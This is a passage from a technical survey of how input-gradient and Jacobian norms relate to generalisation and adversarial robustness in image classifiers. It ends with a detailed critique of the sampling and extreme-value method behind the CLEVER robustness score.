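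Softmax saturation explains these exceptions. The length of the gradient of $p_y$ is roughly proportional to $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is about 0.001 at both $p_y = 0.999$ and $p_y = 0.001$. The gradient therefore has about the same length when the classifier is confidently correct as when it gives the true class almost no probability.

The whole Jacobian also includes the probabilities of the other classes, so a low $p_y$ is not enough to make its norm small. When $p_y$ is close to zero and the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 share the remaining probability equally, Novak and colleagues' approximation for the full norm gives about $0.31\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the average squared length of a logit's gradient. When $p_y = 1/2$ and the other classes share the rest equally, it gives about $0.32\sqrt{M}$. The norm gets close to zero only when nearly all the probability goes to a single class. That class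 may be the wrong one, so a small norm can't be used to tell a confident error from a confident correct answer.

A high norm thus mostly indicates an undecided prediction. This probably explains some of the correlation across networks, because the mean norm rises both with the steepness of the logits and with the number of test images on which the network is undecided, and networks often misclassify such images. It would also help explain why the Jacobian of the logits, which doesn't depend on confidence in this way, predicted test performance less well in these experiments.

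### Noise sensitivity in convolutional networks

Novak and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, but Forouzesh and colleagues tested convolutional ones, including the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. They used their noise measure $S$, the variance of the change in the average logit when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the image. They trained networks of different widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until the training loss was almost zero, and averaged the results over ten runs. The logarithm of $S$ and the logarithm of the test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

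They also offer a reason for the relationship. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(x) = J(x)\,x$, because the network's function on each linear region is a line through the origin. The same matrix therefore determines both how large the logits are and how strongly they respond to noise. Forouzesh and colleagues treat the weights as independent random numbers with mean zero, which makes the variance of the average logit between training runs proportional to $S$. If the training loss is close to zero, they argue, most of the test loss comes from this variation between runs. The result is

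$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,S},$$

where $L$ is the test loss, $\sigma_x^2$ the mean square of an input coordinate and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. They call the approximations crude, since training makes the weights anything but independent, but the formula matched the trend in their data well.

The correlation of $S$ with the test loss was weaker for networks closer to practical use. It was 0.65 for VGG and ResNet networks with test accuracies of up to 87%. For the same networks, the correlation was 0.41 for the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian and 0.12 for the norm of the softmax Jacobian, which Novak and colleagues had preferred.

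These figures don't quite contradict the earlier study, because test loss is a different target from the gap in accuracy. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both the loss and $S$ but not the accuracy, so the loss and $S$ can move together for reasons unrelated to mistakes. An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that this effect is large. For four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, $S$ had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but $-0.76$ with the classification error, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. Forouzesh and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant so that the probabilities better match the actual accuracy. Afterwards, $S$ had a correlation of 0.84 with the loss and 0.09 with the error.

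The claim that $S$ predicts the loss before training also has narrow limits. It held for networks whose initial weights came from a standard normal distribution. The usual He and Xavier initialisations scale the weights so that $S$ is about the same at every width, so it cannot distinguish networks of different widths. *XTinyU-Net* (2026) nevertheless uses the sensitivity of untrained networks to choose the size of a U-Net, an architecture common in image segmentation. It relies on sensitivity rising when the network becomes too narrow, whereas sensitivity rises with width in the formula that Forouzesh and colleagues derive for standard normal weights. The direction of the relationship therefore depends on how the network is built and initialised.

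### Which directions modern networks respond to

More recent work has looked at how sensitivity is distributed over directions as well as its total size. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines the Jacobian of the penultimate layer, just before the logits. In a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 input coordinates, typically only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. On average, less than 0.5% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in 15 of 3,072 perpendicular directions. The network can therefore respond very little to random noise and still respond strongly to a perturbation in those few directions.

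*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) measured the same kind of spectrum in four large image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use. In CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, a few directions carried most of the sensitivity, while in Barlow Twins it was spread much more evenly. So two encoders with the same Frobenius norm could have very different spectral norms. These measurements extend the method to modern architectures but don't test the correlation with the generalisation gap that Novak and colleagues reported.

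### Gradient norms and resistance to attacks

Novak and colleagues say that they analyse average-case sensitivity and typical generalisation, whereas work on adversarial examples deals with highly specific perturbations. Forouzesh and colleagues make the same distinction, so evidence about attacks has to come from experiments that attack the networks.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared publicly available ImageNet models on 10,000 validation images. They measured the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input,

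$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = -\sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\nabla(f_y - f_j),$$

which stays large on confident errors but still vanishes on confident correct answers, where every $p_j$ in the sum is tiny. They used the 1-norm because their attacks limit the change to each pixel, here to 4/255 of the full range. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks, some of which use gradients and some of which don't. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has perturbed.

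| Model | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Mean gradient norm | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.4% | 3,013 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 57 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.8% | 3,892 | 0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.9% | 37 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | Standard | 86.1% | 2,408 | 0% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.5% | 34 | 59.6% |

Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of a vision transformer. Adversarial training lowered the mean norm by a factor of 53 to 104, so the norm clearly separates the standard models from the adversarially trained ones. There is less evidence about differences within each group. The three standard models have different norms but all have zero accuracy under attack, and three adversarially trained models of different architectures are too few to establish a ranking.

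Adversarial training changes many things about a network, so the table can't show that the smaller gradients themselves help. Experiments that control the gradient directly are better evidence. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports one on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network. The experimenters used a training penalty to steer the size of the true-class Jacobian towards a series of targets, and trained eight networks for each target. The success rate of an iterative gradient attack rose clearly with Jacobian size. The experimenters warn that differences in this size can confound comparisons between defences.

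Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B transformer with a penalty on the gradient norm at clean images only. It kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. This is strong evidence that lowering the gradient norm can produce real robustness. But the method depended heavily on the activation function. A ResNet-50 with smooth GELU units reached 30.0% under attack, while the same network with ReLU units reached only 6.8%, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 16.9%. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work. The ReLU result looks more like a failure of training than a case of small gradients without robustness.

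A network with small gradients might only appear robust, because many attacks rely on gradients. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) tested for this by attacking gradient-penalised networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with gradient-free methods, and found no sign that the penalty merely hides the gradients. AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free attack.

### Ranking similar networks

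Gradients are less reliable for judging which of two comparable networks is more robust. The adversarially trained Swin-B was 3.6 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than the best gradient-penalised version, although its slightly higher mean gradient would predict lower robustness.

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 6,466 architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. They ranked the networks by the mean Frobenius norm of their Jacobians and by their accuracy under several attacks. The rankings agreed well for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and for other attacks when the perturbations were very small. At larger sizes the agreement broke down, especially for APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. This would be expected, because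 the Jacobian is a derivative at a single point and describes the network only near that point.

The agreement with FGSM is weaker evidence than it may seem, because FGSM itself uses only the gradient at the clean image. High accuracy under FGSM also may not carry over to other attacks. Jung and colleagues searched for the architecture with the best accuracy under FGSM, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. The architectures they found averaged 69.1% accuracy, close to the best possible value of 69.2%. Under APGD, the same architectures averaged only 23.2%, while the best architecture in the collection reached 54.0%.

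Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, used the same architectures to predict robustness from 15 simple measurements, most of them taken before training. They report the share of variation explained, $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for one worse than always guessing the mean. On CIFAR-10, all 15 measurements together reached 0.97 for clean accuracy and 0.66 for accuracy under APGD. The most useful single measurement, a score for how much the Jacobians at different images resemble each other, reached 0.84 for clean accuracy but 0.002 under APGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, however, the same score reached 0.61 for clean accuracy and 0.64 under APGD.

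In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models, most of them with some form of adversarial training. They compared the input-gradient norm with the robust generalisation gap, which is the accuracy under attack on training images minus that on test images. The rank correlation was $-0.42$, so models with smaller gradients tended to have larger gaps, which seems the wrong way round. But a large gap doesn't mean low robustness. A model that fails under attack on every image has no gap, while some of these models resisted every attack on the training images and at most 65% on the test images. Kim and colleagues measured the gradients on the training images, where an overfitted model is likely to be flat. Their result is therefore a reason not to judge a model by gradients at the points used to train it.

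### Small gradients on single images

A small gradient can be badly misleading about whether an individual image will withstand an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also split the images by whether they withstood PGD10 (projected gradient descent with ten steps). In the standard ResNet-50, the mean gradient norm was 0.03 on the images that withstood the attack and 3,021 on the others. Taken alone, this difference looks like excellent evidence that small gradients protect an image.

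However, only 25 of the 10,000 images (0.25%) withstood PGD10, and none of those withstood AutoAttack. Similarly, between 2% and 3% of the images withstood PGD10 on the standard Swin models, and none withstood AutoAttack. PGD10 follows the gradient of the loss, so it makes little progress where that gradient is close to zero. On these images, the small norm predicted that a weak attack would fail, even though a perturbation of the permitted size could fool the model.

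## Looking for the steepest slope by random sampling

The margin-over-Lipschitz bound requires the steepest slope in a whole ball, but the gradient at a data point gives only the slope at that point. We can estimate the steepest slope by measuring slopes at many random places in the ball and keeping the largest. Each slope comes from either comparing the function's values at a pair of points or computing the gradient at one point. Neither method can return more than the true local Lipschitz constant $L$, and in the input space of an image classifier, comparing pairs returns far less.

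### Slopes between pairs of points

The pair method comes from global optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a function that may have many valleys. Some of its algorithms need to know in advance how fast the function can change. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, proposed a way to estimate this from random samples. Applied to a margin function $g$, the method goes as follows:

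1. Draw $n$ pairs of points $(x_i, y_i)$ at random from the region.
2. Compute the slope $|g(x_i) - g(y_i)| / \|x_i - y_i\|_p$ for each pair and keep the largest.
3. Repeat the first two steps $m$ times, which gives $m$ largest slopes.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a definite upper end, to these $m$ values and take the upper end as the estimate of $L$.

The last step extrapolates beyond the samples, as CLEVER does. Without this step, the estimate is the largest slope in the sample. That slope cannot exceed $L$, because $L$ is by definition the largest slope over all pairs in the region and the sample contains only some of them.

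The method needs no derivatives, so it also works when only the function's outputs are available. However, the slope between two points is an average over the line between them, so it can understate the steepest slope. In the one-dimensional example, on the interval from $-1$ to 1, the size of the slope jumps from 0.2 to 10.2 at $t = 0.8$. The pair 0.85 and 0.95 gives the full 10.2, but the pair 0.5 and 0.9 gives only 2.7, because most of the line between them is shallow. To find the full slope, both points have to lie beyond 0.8, which has a probability of 1% for a uniformly drawn pair. In one dimension, 500 pairs include at least one such pair with a probability above 99%.

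### Gradient norms at sampled points

Weng and colleagues sampled points uniformly from the ball $B_p(x_0, R)$ and computed the gradient norm $\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$ at each with one backward pass. For each image and rival class, they used 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 gradients, and kept the largest norm in each batch. The plain sampled maximum is the largest of these 500 values.

This maximum can't exceed $L$ either. Take a point $x$ inside the ball where $g$ has a gradient, and let $v$ be the direction of length 1 in which $g$ rises fastest. For a small step $h$, the ratio

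$$\frac{|g(x + hv) - g(x)|}{h}$$

is the slope between two points of the ball, so it is at most $L$. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the ratio approaches $\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$, which must therefore be at most $L$ too.

Gradient sampling measures the slope at a point instead of the average slope along the line between a pair of points. In the one-dimensional example, a single point beyond 0.8 is therefore enough, and one draw in ten lands there. Gradient sampling also finds the steepest direction at each point automatically, which matters much more when there are thousands of directions.

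The sampling takes a moderate amount of computing time. On one graphics card from 2017, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3. Running 500 batches for one image and one rival class would therefore take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3.

The released scoring script, *clever.py* by Weng and Zhang (2017), supports both methods. One option replaces the gradient norms with pair slopes, and another skips the extreme-value fit and returns the plain sampled maximum. The script also uses the plain maximum when none of its fits is acceptable. It then divides the margin by the estimate. The proof requires capping the result at $R$, but the script doesn't do this, so users have to apply the cap themselves.

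Both sampled maxima can only underestimate $L$, so they err in the unsafe direction. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that gradient sampling may need very many points to give a good estimate, and that there is no way to tell how close the estimate is to the true maximum.

### Why pair slopes fail in high dimension

Suppose that $g$ is linear with gradient $w$, and measure distances in the 2-norm. A single sampled gradient then gives the steepest slope exactly, $\|w\|_2$. The slope between two random points is $|\langle w, u\rangle|$, where $u$ is the direction from one point to the other. If the points come uniformly from a ball, $u$ is a uniformly random direction, so a typical pair slope is smaller than the steepest slope by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Sampling more pairs barely helps, because with the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR image, fewer than one pair in $10^{190}$ would have even half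 the steepest slope.

Averaging makes this worse when $g$ is not linear. Two random points in a ball of radius 5 in this space are typically about 7.1 apart. The slope between them is therefore an average over a line many times longer than most adversarial perturbations, so a short steep stretch hardly affects it.

Weng and colleagues compared the pair method, which they called SLOPE, with their own on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both methods used the extreme-value fit. Their scores below are margins divided by an estimate of $L$, so a larger score means a smaller estimated slope. The attack is Carlini–Wagner, and all figures are averages for 2-norm perturbations aimed at the least likely class. In the bounded ReLU networks, each unit's output has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

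| Network | Score from pair slopes | Score from sampled gradients | Ratio | Perturbation found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 8.028 | 1.409 | 5.7 | 2.575 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9.947 | 1.257 | 7.9 | 2.377 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 52.058 | 3.312 | 15.7 | 2.349 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 5.013 | 0.620 | 8.1 | 1.123 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.630 | 0.156 | 16.9 | 0.836 |
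| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 4.125 | 0.140 | 29.5 | 0.407 |

If every score were a true lower bound on the perturbation needed, the average score could not exceed the average perturbation that the attack found on the same images. The pair-slope scores exceed it in every row, even after capping at the radius of 5. In the $\infty$-norm, the pair-slope score for the convolutional MNIST network was 0.996, where 1 is the largest change that a pixel allows. If this were a true lower bound, one could change every pixel by almost its full range, enough to turn the image into a different digit, without changing the prediction.

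The linear case can show whether dimension alone explains the gap. In that case, each pair slope is roughly $\|w\|_2\,|Z|/\sqrt{d}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the largest of 1,024 values of $|Z|$ averages about 3.4. A batch of 1,024 pairs should therefore underestimate the slope by a factor of $\sqrt{d}/3.4$, which is 16 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for MNIST. The observed ratios for the convolutional networks are 17 and 8.

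This is only an order-of-magnitude check, and the agreement is closer than its assumptions justify. It assumes a nearly linear margin function and considers one batch at a time, but the fitted upper end must be at least as large as the largest slope across all 500 batches. The largest of 512,000 values of $|Z|$ averages about 4.9, which lowers the predicted factors to 11 and 6. The other networks in the table have the same input dimensions, yet their ratios fall both above and below the prediction. Dimension explains why the ratios are around ten rather than one, but not their exact values.

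In the table, the bounded ReLU network on MNIST has an average score of 3.312 from sampled gradients, but the attack needed only 2.349 on average. So for at least some of these images, the estimated slope was too small to give a valid bound, even with 512,000 gradients and the extrapolation.

### Where uniform samples land

Uniform sampling sounds as if it covers the ball evenly, and by volume it does. But in high dimension nearly all of a ball's volume lies at its edge. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$, whichever $p$-norm defines the ball, so the chance that a uniform sample lands within distance $r$ of the centre is

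$$\Big(\frac{r}{R}\Big)^d .$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, the chance of landing within 99% of the radius is $0.99^{3072}$, or about 4 in $10^{14}$.

Weng and colleagues set $R = 5$ in all their experiments. For a CIFAR image, half of the samples lie more than 4.998 away from it, and even the closest of 512,000 samples is typically about 4.98 away. The Carlini–Wagner attack on the convolutional CIFAR network succeeded at average distances from 0.19 to 0.84, depending on the target class. A uniform sample lands within 0.84 of the image with a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{2400}$, so in practice the method never measures a slope at the distances where the attacks succeed.

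A step of length 5, spread randomly over 3,072 pixel values, changes a typical value by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each sampled gradient is therefore computed at a visibly noisy copy of the photograph.

The samples are far from the image but have moved very little in any fixed direction, such as the one that leads to the nearest class boundary. The movement along such a direction is typically $5/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.09, and the largest among 512,000 samples is about 0.43. The attack aimed at the least likely class needed to move 0.84 on average, so even samples much farther from the image than that don't move far enough in the direction that matters.

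Choosing a smaller radius doesn't fix this. With $R = 0.84$, almost every sample lies 0.84 from the image, but the typical movement in a fixed direction shrinks to 0.015. The samples would be at the right distance from the image but still far from the adversarial example.

The samples come from the edge, where the slopes may be steeper than those near the image. In that case, the score is smaller than it needs to be, which is an error on the safe side. Novak and colleagues found that networks are less sensitive near training images than between them, which suggests that this could be common, but they moved towards other images, not towards noise. If a margin function is steep near the image and flat further out, the sample misses the steep part and the score is too large.

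These figures assume uniform sampling, as Weng and colleagues specify. A program that first drew a random distance between 0 and $R$ and then a random direction would place many more samples close to the image. Its samples would still move very little in any one direction.

### The chance of missing a steep region

Let $v$ be the share of the ball's volume in which the slope exceeds some value. One uniform sample misses this region with probability $1-v$, so $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability

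$$(1-v)^N .$$

In the one-dimensional example with $R = 1$, the steep part runs from 0.8 to 1, a tenth of the interval. The probability that ten gradient samples all miss it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If they do, the capped estimate is 1, above the true value of 0.882. With a hundred samples, the probability of this error would fall to about 3 in 100,000.

The same function gives a very different result in the space of CIFAR images. Let $t$ now be the distance moved from $x_0$ along one fixed direction, let $g$ depend only on $t$, and set $R = 5$. The minimum adversarial perturbation is still 0.882, but the steep part of the ball, where $t > 0.8$, fills only about 2 parts in $10^{19}$ of the volume. All 512,000 sampled gradients will almost certainly have a norm of 0.2, which gives a score of 5, nearly six times the true distance. An even chance of sampling the steep part at least once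 would require about $3 \times 10^{18}$ samples.

Repeating the calculation would not reveal the mistake. *CLEVER*, Zhang's guide to the released code, notes that scores may vary slightly between runs because the method relies on sampling, but in this example every run would return 0.2. Agreement between runs shows only that the samples come from similar places, which may not include the steepest one.

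For real networks, the volumes of the steep regions are unknown. Weng and colleagues worked out the distribution of gradient norms for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each of its $U$ hidden units switches on or off across a flat boundary, and the gradient is constant in each region between these boundaries. The chance of sampling a given gradient norm is exactly the share of the ball that the regions with that norm occupy. The number of regions is at most

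$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{U}{i},$$

which is 7 for three units in a plane. For 100 units and the 784 inputs of MNIST it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Many of these regions may lie outside the ball or not exist at all, but a sample of 512,000 can visit only a minute fraction of a number that large.

A sampled maximum supports a statistical conclusion only about volume. After 512,000 uniform samples, one can say with 95% confidence that slopes steeper than the largest one found fill less than about 6 millionths of the ball. That bound would be reassuring in low dimension, but not in the space of CIFAR images, where the inner ball of radius 4.98 fills an even smaller share and contains every perturbation of interest. The function could be steeper everywhere in this inner ball, and there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that none of the samples landed there.

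Weng and colleagues recommend starting with a small number of batches, doubling it repeatedly, and stopping once the score stays roughly the same. On most of their networks, the score hardly changed between 50 and 500 batches. The exception was the bounded ReLU network on MNIST, whose average score exceeded the attack's perturbations; more samples improved its estimate. This check can therefore expose a sample that is clearly too small, but it can't establish that a stable score is right, because a region with a share of 2 in $10^{19}$ has no effect at 50 batches or at 500.

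*Stochastic Sample Approximations* replaces uniform sampling with an upper-confidence-bound rule, which takes more samples where large slopes seem likely but still tries places about which little is known. The estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows without limit. A robustness guarantee would require knowing how far off the estimate is after a particular number of samples, which consistency doesn't establish. Directed search goes further by following the function uphill towards steeper slopes.

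Control engineers still use sampled Lipschitz estimates in 2026, for systems with far fewer dimensions. Chang, Shakeri and Mesbahi (2026), in *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis*, sample points on the surface of a sphere around a planned trajectory, and they acknowledge that their stability result then holds only "empirically". Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, suggest Wood and Zhang's method for systems with recorded data, and warn that the estimate must not fall below the true constant. But in one of their simulations, overestimating the constant as 2.00 instead of 1.73 cut the share of the safe region that their algorithm could explore from 100% to about 1%.

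## Estimating the steepest slope with extreme value theory: the CLEVER score

The largest gradient norm in a sample never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant $L$ and is usually smaller. Weng and colleagues tried to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Its earliest method, as *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2016) recounts, fits a curve to annual maxima. An engineer might fit such a curve to a river's highest level in each year to estimate floods larger than any on record. CLEVER estimates $L$ in the same way, by fitting a curve to the largest gradient norm in each batch of random points.

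### The three limit distributions

Let $Y$ be the gradient norm at a random point of the ball, and let $F(y)$ be the probability that $Y \le y$. The largest of $n$ independent values of $Y$ is at most $y$ only if all of them are, so its distribution function is $F(y)^n$. As $n$ grows, $F(y)^n$ goes to zero for every $y$ below the upper end of the range, so the maximum converges to a constant. To see how the maximum varies when $n$ is large, we have to rescale it by subtracting a number $m_n$ and dividing by a positive number $s_n$.

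The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes what can remain after zooming in. Suppose that for some choice of $m_n$ and $s_n$ the function $F(s_n z + m_n)^n$ converges to a distribution that is not concentrated on a single point. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, the limit belongs to one of three families:

| Family | Distribution function | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp(-e^{-z})$ for all $z$ | none |
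| Fréchet | $\exp(-z^{-c})$ for $z > 0$ | none |
| Reverse Weibull | $\exp(-(-z)^{c})$ for $z < 0$ | $z = 0$ |

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. It only restricts what the limit can be if there is one.

CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family. With its shift and scale written out, the distribution function is

$$G(y) = \exp\Big\{-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\Big\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

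where $a$ is the end-point, $b$ the scale and $c$ the shape. This family appears when the samples thin out towards $L$ like a power. Suppose that the share of the ball with slopes above $L - s$ is $(s/k)^c$ for some constant $k$. The probability that all $n$ samples stay below $L - s$ is then $(1-(s/k)^c)^n$, and substituting $s = k\,n^{-1/c} z$ gives

$$\Big(1 - \frac{z^c}{n}\Big)^n \to e^{-z^c}.$$

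The substitution also shows that the typical gap between the sampled maximum and $L$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/c}$. Taking ten times as many samples reduces the gap by 90% when $c = 1$, but by only 21% when $c = 10$.

### From batch maxima to a score

The name CLEVER stands for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". "Cross" refers to the margin function, whose Lipschitz constant involves two different logits. For one image and one rival class $j$, the algorithm works as follows:

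1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius $R = 5$ around the image, compute the gradient norm of $g_j$ at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this until there are 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that give the observed maxima the highest probability density.
4. Take the fitted end-point $\hat a$ as the estimate of $L$.
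5. Return the score $\min\{g_j(x_0)/\hat a,\; R\}$.

For an untargeted score, which allows any change of class, the algorithm runs once for each rival and returns the smallest result.

A reverse Weibull distribution has zero density above its end-point, so $\hat a$ can't be smaller than the largest value in the sample. The fit can therefore only lower the score compared with using the sampled maximum. However, $\hat a$ can overestimate or underestimate $L$, whereas a sampled maximum can't exceed it.

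The running time depends on the network and the number of rival classes. On the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used, a batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, so 500 batches for one rival take about 42 minutes. At that rate, running the untargeted algorithm as written on a single ImageNet image, with 999 rivals, would take about 29 days. Weng and colleagues report untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR. Using 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score, and would cut the time for one rival on ResNet-50 to between four and eight minutes.

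### Scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 networks. Four classify MNIST digits: a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One version uses defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities an earlier network produced, and the other uses bounded ReLU. Four more networks with the same designs classify CIFAR images. The remaining three are ImageNet networks with publicly available weights: ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet.

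They used 500 test images for each of the smaller networks and 100 for each ImageNet network, and skipped any that the network misclassified. For each image they chose three target classes: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up, which is usually the easiest to reach. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method on the same images and targets. Both attacks always succeeded, so every score can be compared with a successful attack. The table gives the average results for 2-norm perturbations towards the runner-up.

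| Network | CLEVER score | Perturbation found by Carlini–Wagner | Score ÷ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.383 | 1.128 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.987 | 1.504 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.330 | 1.542 | 0.86 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.583 | 1.404 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | 0.599 | 0.262 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR, convolutional | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR, distilled | 0.220 | 0.296 | 0.74 |
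| CIFAR, bounded ReLU | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.34 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.234 | 0.287 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.63 |
| MobileNet | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.76 |

On eight of the 11 networks, the average score is below the average perturbation, as a lower bound should be, and on most of these it isn't trivially small. On the other three, the average score is above the average perturbation, so at least some of the scores on those networks are not lower bounds. The worst case is the CIFAR network with one hidden layer, where the score is more than twice the perturbation. For the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, the average score is too large for all three targets, including a random class (a score of 2.565 against a perturbation of 1.923). In total, 5 of the 33 averages for the 2-norm are too large.

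Another oddity is that the CLEVER scores of the two networks with one hidden layer barely changed between target classes, although some classes were much easier to reach than others. On CIFAR, the perturbation that the attack needed was 77% smaller for the runner-up class than for the least likely class (0.262 versus 1.123), while the score fell only from 0.620 to 0.599. On MNIST, the perturbation fell by 56% and the score by 2%.

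An average can also hide failures on individual images. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for a quarter of the images when the target was the least likely class, 23% when it was random, and 15% when it was the runner-up, even though all three averages look fine. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4% of the images. The true error rates could be higher, because a score can exceed the minimum adversarial perturbation without exceeding the one the attack found.

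In the $\infty$-norm, the scores of the three ImageNet networks never exceeded the perturbation from either attack. But these scores were also much smaller relative to the attacks. For ResNet-50, they averaged 0.001 to 0.002, while the better attack needed 0.010 to 0.015, so $L$ could be several times too small without the score exceeding an attack's perturbation. One of the $\infty$-norm averages for the smaller networks was still too large. On the CIFAR network with one hidden layer, the score for the runner-up averaged 0.014, while the iterative gradient attack needed only 0.013.

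A score that is wrong in absolute terms might still rank networks correctly. Both defences raised the scores on MNIST, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the defended networks are more resilient, but their attack results don't support this for bounded ReLU. Adding bounded ReLU to the convolutional MNIST network raised the average score for the least likely class from 1.257 to 3.312, but the perturbation that the attack needed dropped slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. In the untargeted results, the score rose from 0.721 to 0.833, while the perturbation fell from 1.500 to 1.337. On CIFAR, bounded ReLU lowered both the scores and the perturbations, so it doesn't help by either measure.

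Weng and colleagues also use the scores to judge the attacks. When a score is close to the size of the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, they take this as evidence that the attack is nearly optimal, and when the gap is large, they suggest that a better attack may exist. Both conclusions assume that the score is trustworthy, which the comparison was supposed to test. A large gap may also come from the margin-over-Lipschitz bound itself, which was nine times too small in the one-dimensional example even with the exact value of $L$.

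### Bounded slopes without a reverse Weibull limit

The gradient norm in the ball is bounded, so the limit distribution of its maximum must have a finite upper end-point. Among the extreme value families, only the reverse Weibull has one. CLEVER estimates this end-point, $L$, from the batch maxima by maximum likelihood.

It is true that a bounded variable can't have a Fréchet limit. It can have a Gumbel limit, however, even though the Gumbel distribution itself has no upper end. This happens when the samples thin out towards the end-point faster than any power. Suppose that $L = 1$ and that

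$$P(Y > 1 - s) = e^{1 - 1/s} \quad \text{for } 0 < s \le 1 .$$

To find the limit, we write $1/s = 1 + \ln n + z$. Then $P(Y > 1-s) = e^{-z}/n$, and the probability that all $n$ samples are at or below $1 - s$ is $(1 - e^{-z}/n)^n$, which converges to the Gumbel function $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

For such a variable, a typical maximum of 1,024 samples is $1 - 1/(1+\ln 1024)$, or about 0.87. A reverse Weibull distribution with $c$ near 4.3 fits these maxima so closely that the two distribution functions differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, but its end-point is about 0.94 rather than 1. CLEVER's estimate of $L$ would therefore be 6% too low, and its score 6% too high. This error is small, but more batches of the same size would not remove it, because it comes from fitting the wrong family of distributions.

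ReLU networks violate a more basic condition of the theorem, and the proof is in the appendix by Weng and colleagues. With one hidden layer, there are finitely many linear regions, so the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. (They call the distribution function "piece-wise linear" in the printed theorem, but correctly derive in the proof that it is piecewise constant.) Let $v$ be the share of the ball where the norm has its largest value. The maximum of $n$ samples falls below this value with probability $(1-v)^n$, which goes to zero. For large $n$, the function $F^n$ therefore takes only values close to 0 or equal to 1, so no shift or rescaling can make it converge to one of the three smooth curves, as the theorem requires. The same holds for deeper ReLU networks, which also have finitely many linear regions.

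The number of regions can be so large that 1,024 samples will almost never hit the steepest one. The distribution may then look smooth at the scale of the sample, and a reverse Weibull curve could still fit the batch maxima well. But the theorem would no longer connect the curve's end-point to $L$, because the curve would describe only the regions that the sample reached, which don't include the one that determines $L$.

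### Extrapolating in thousands of dimensions

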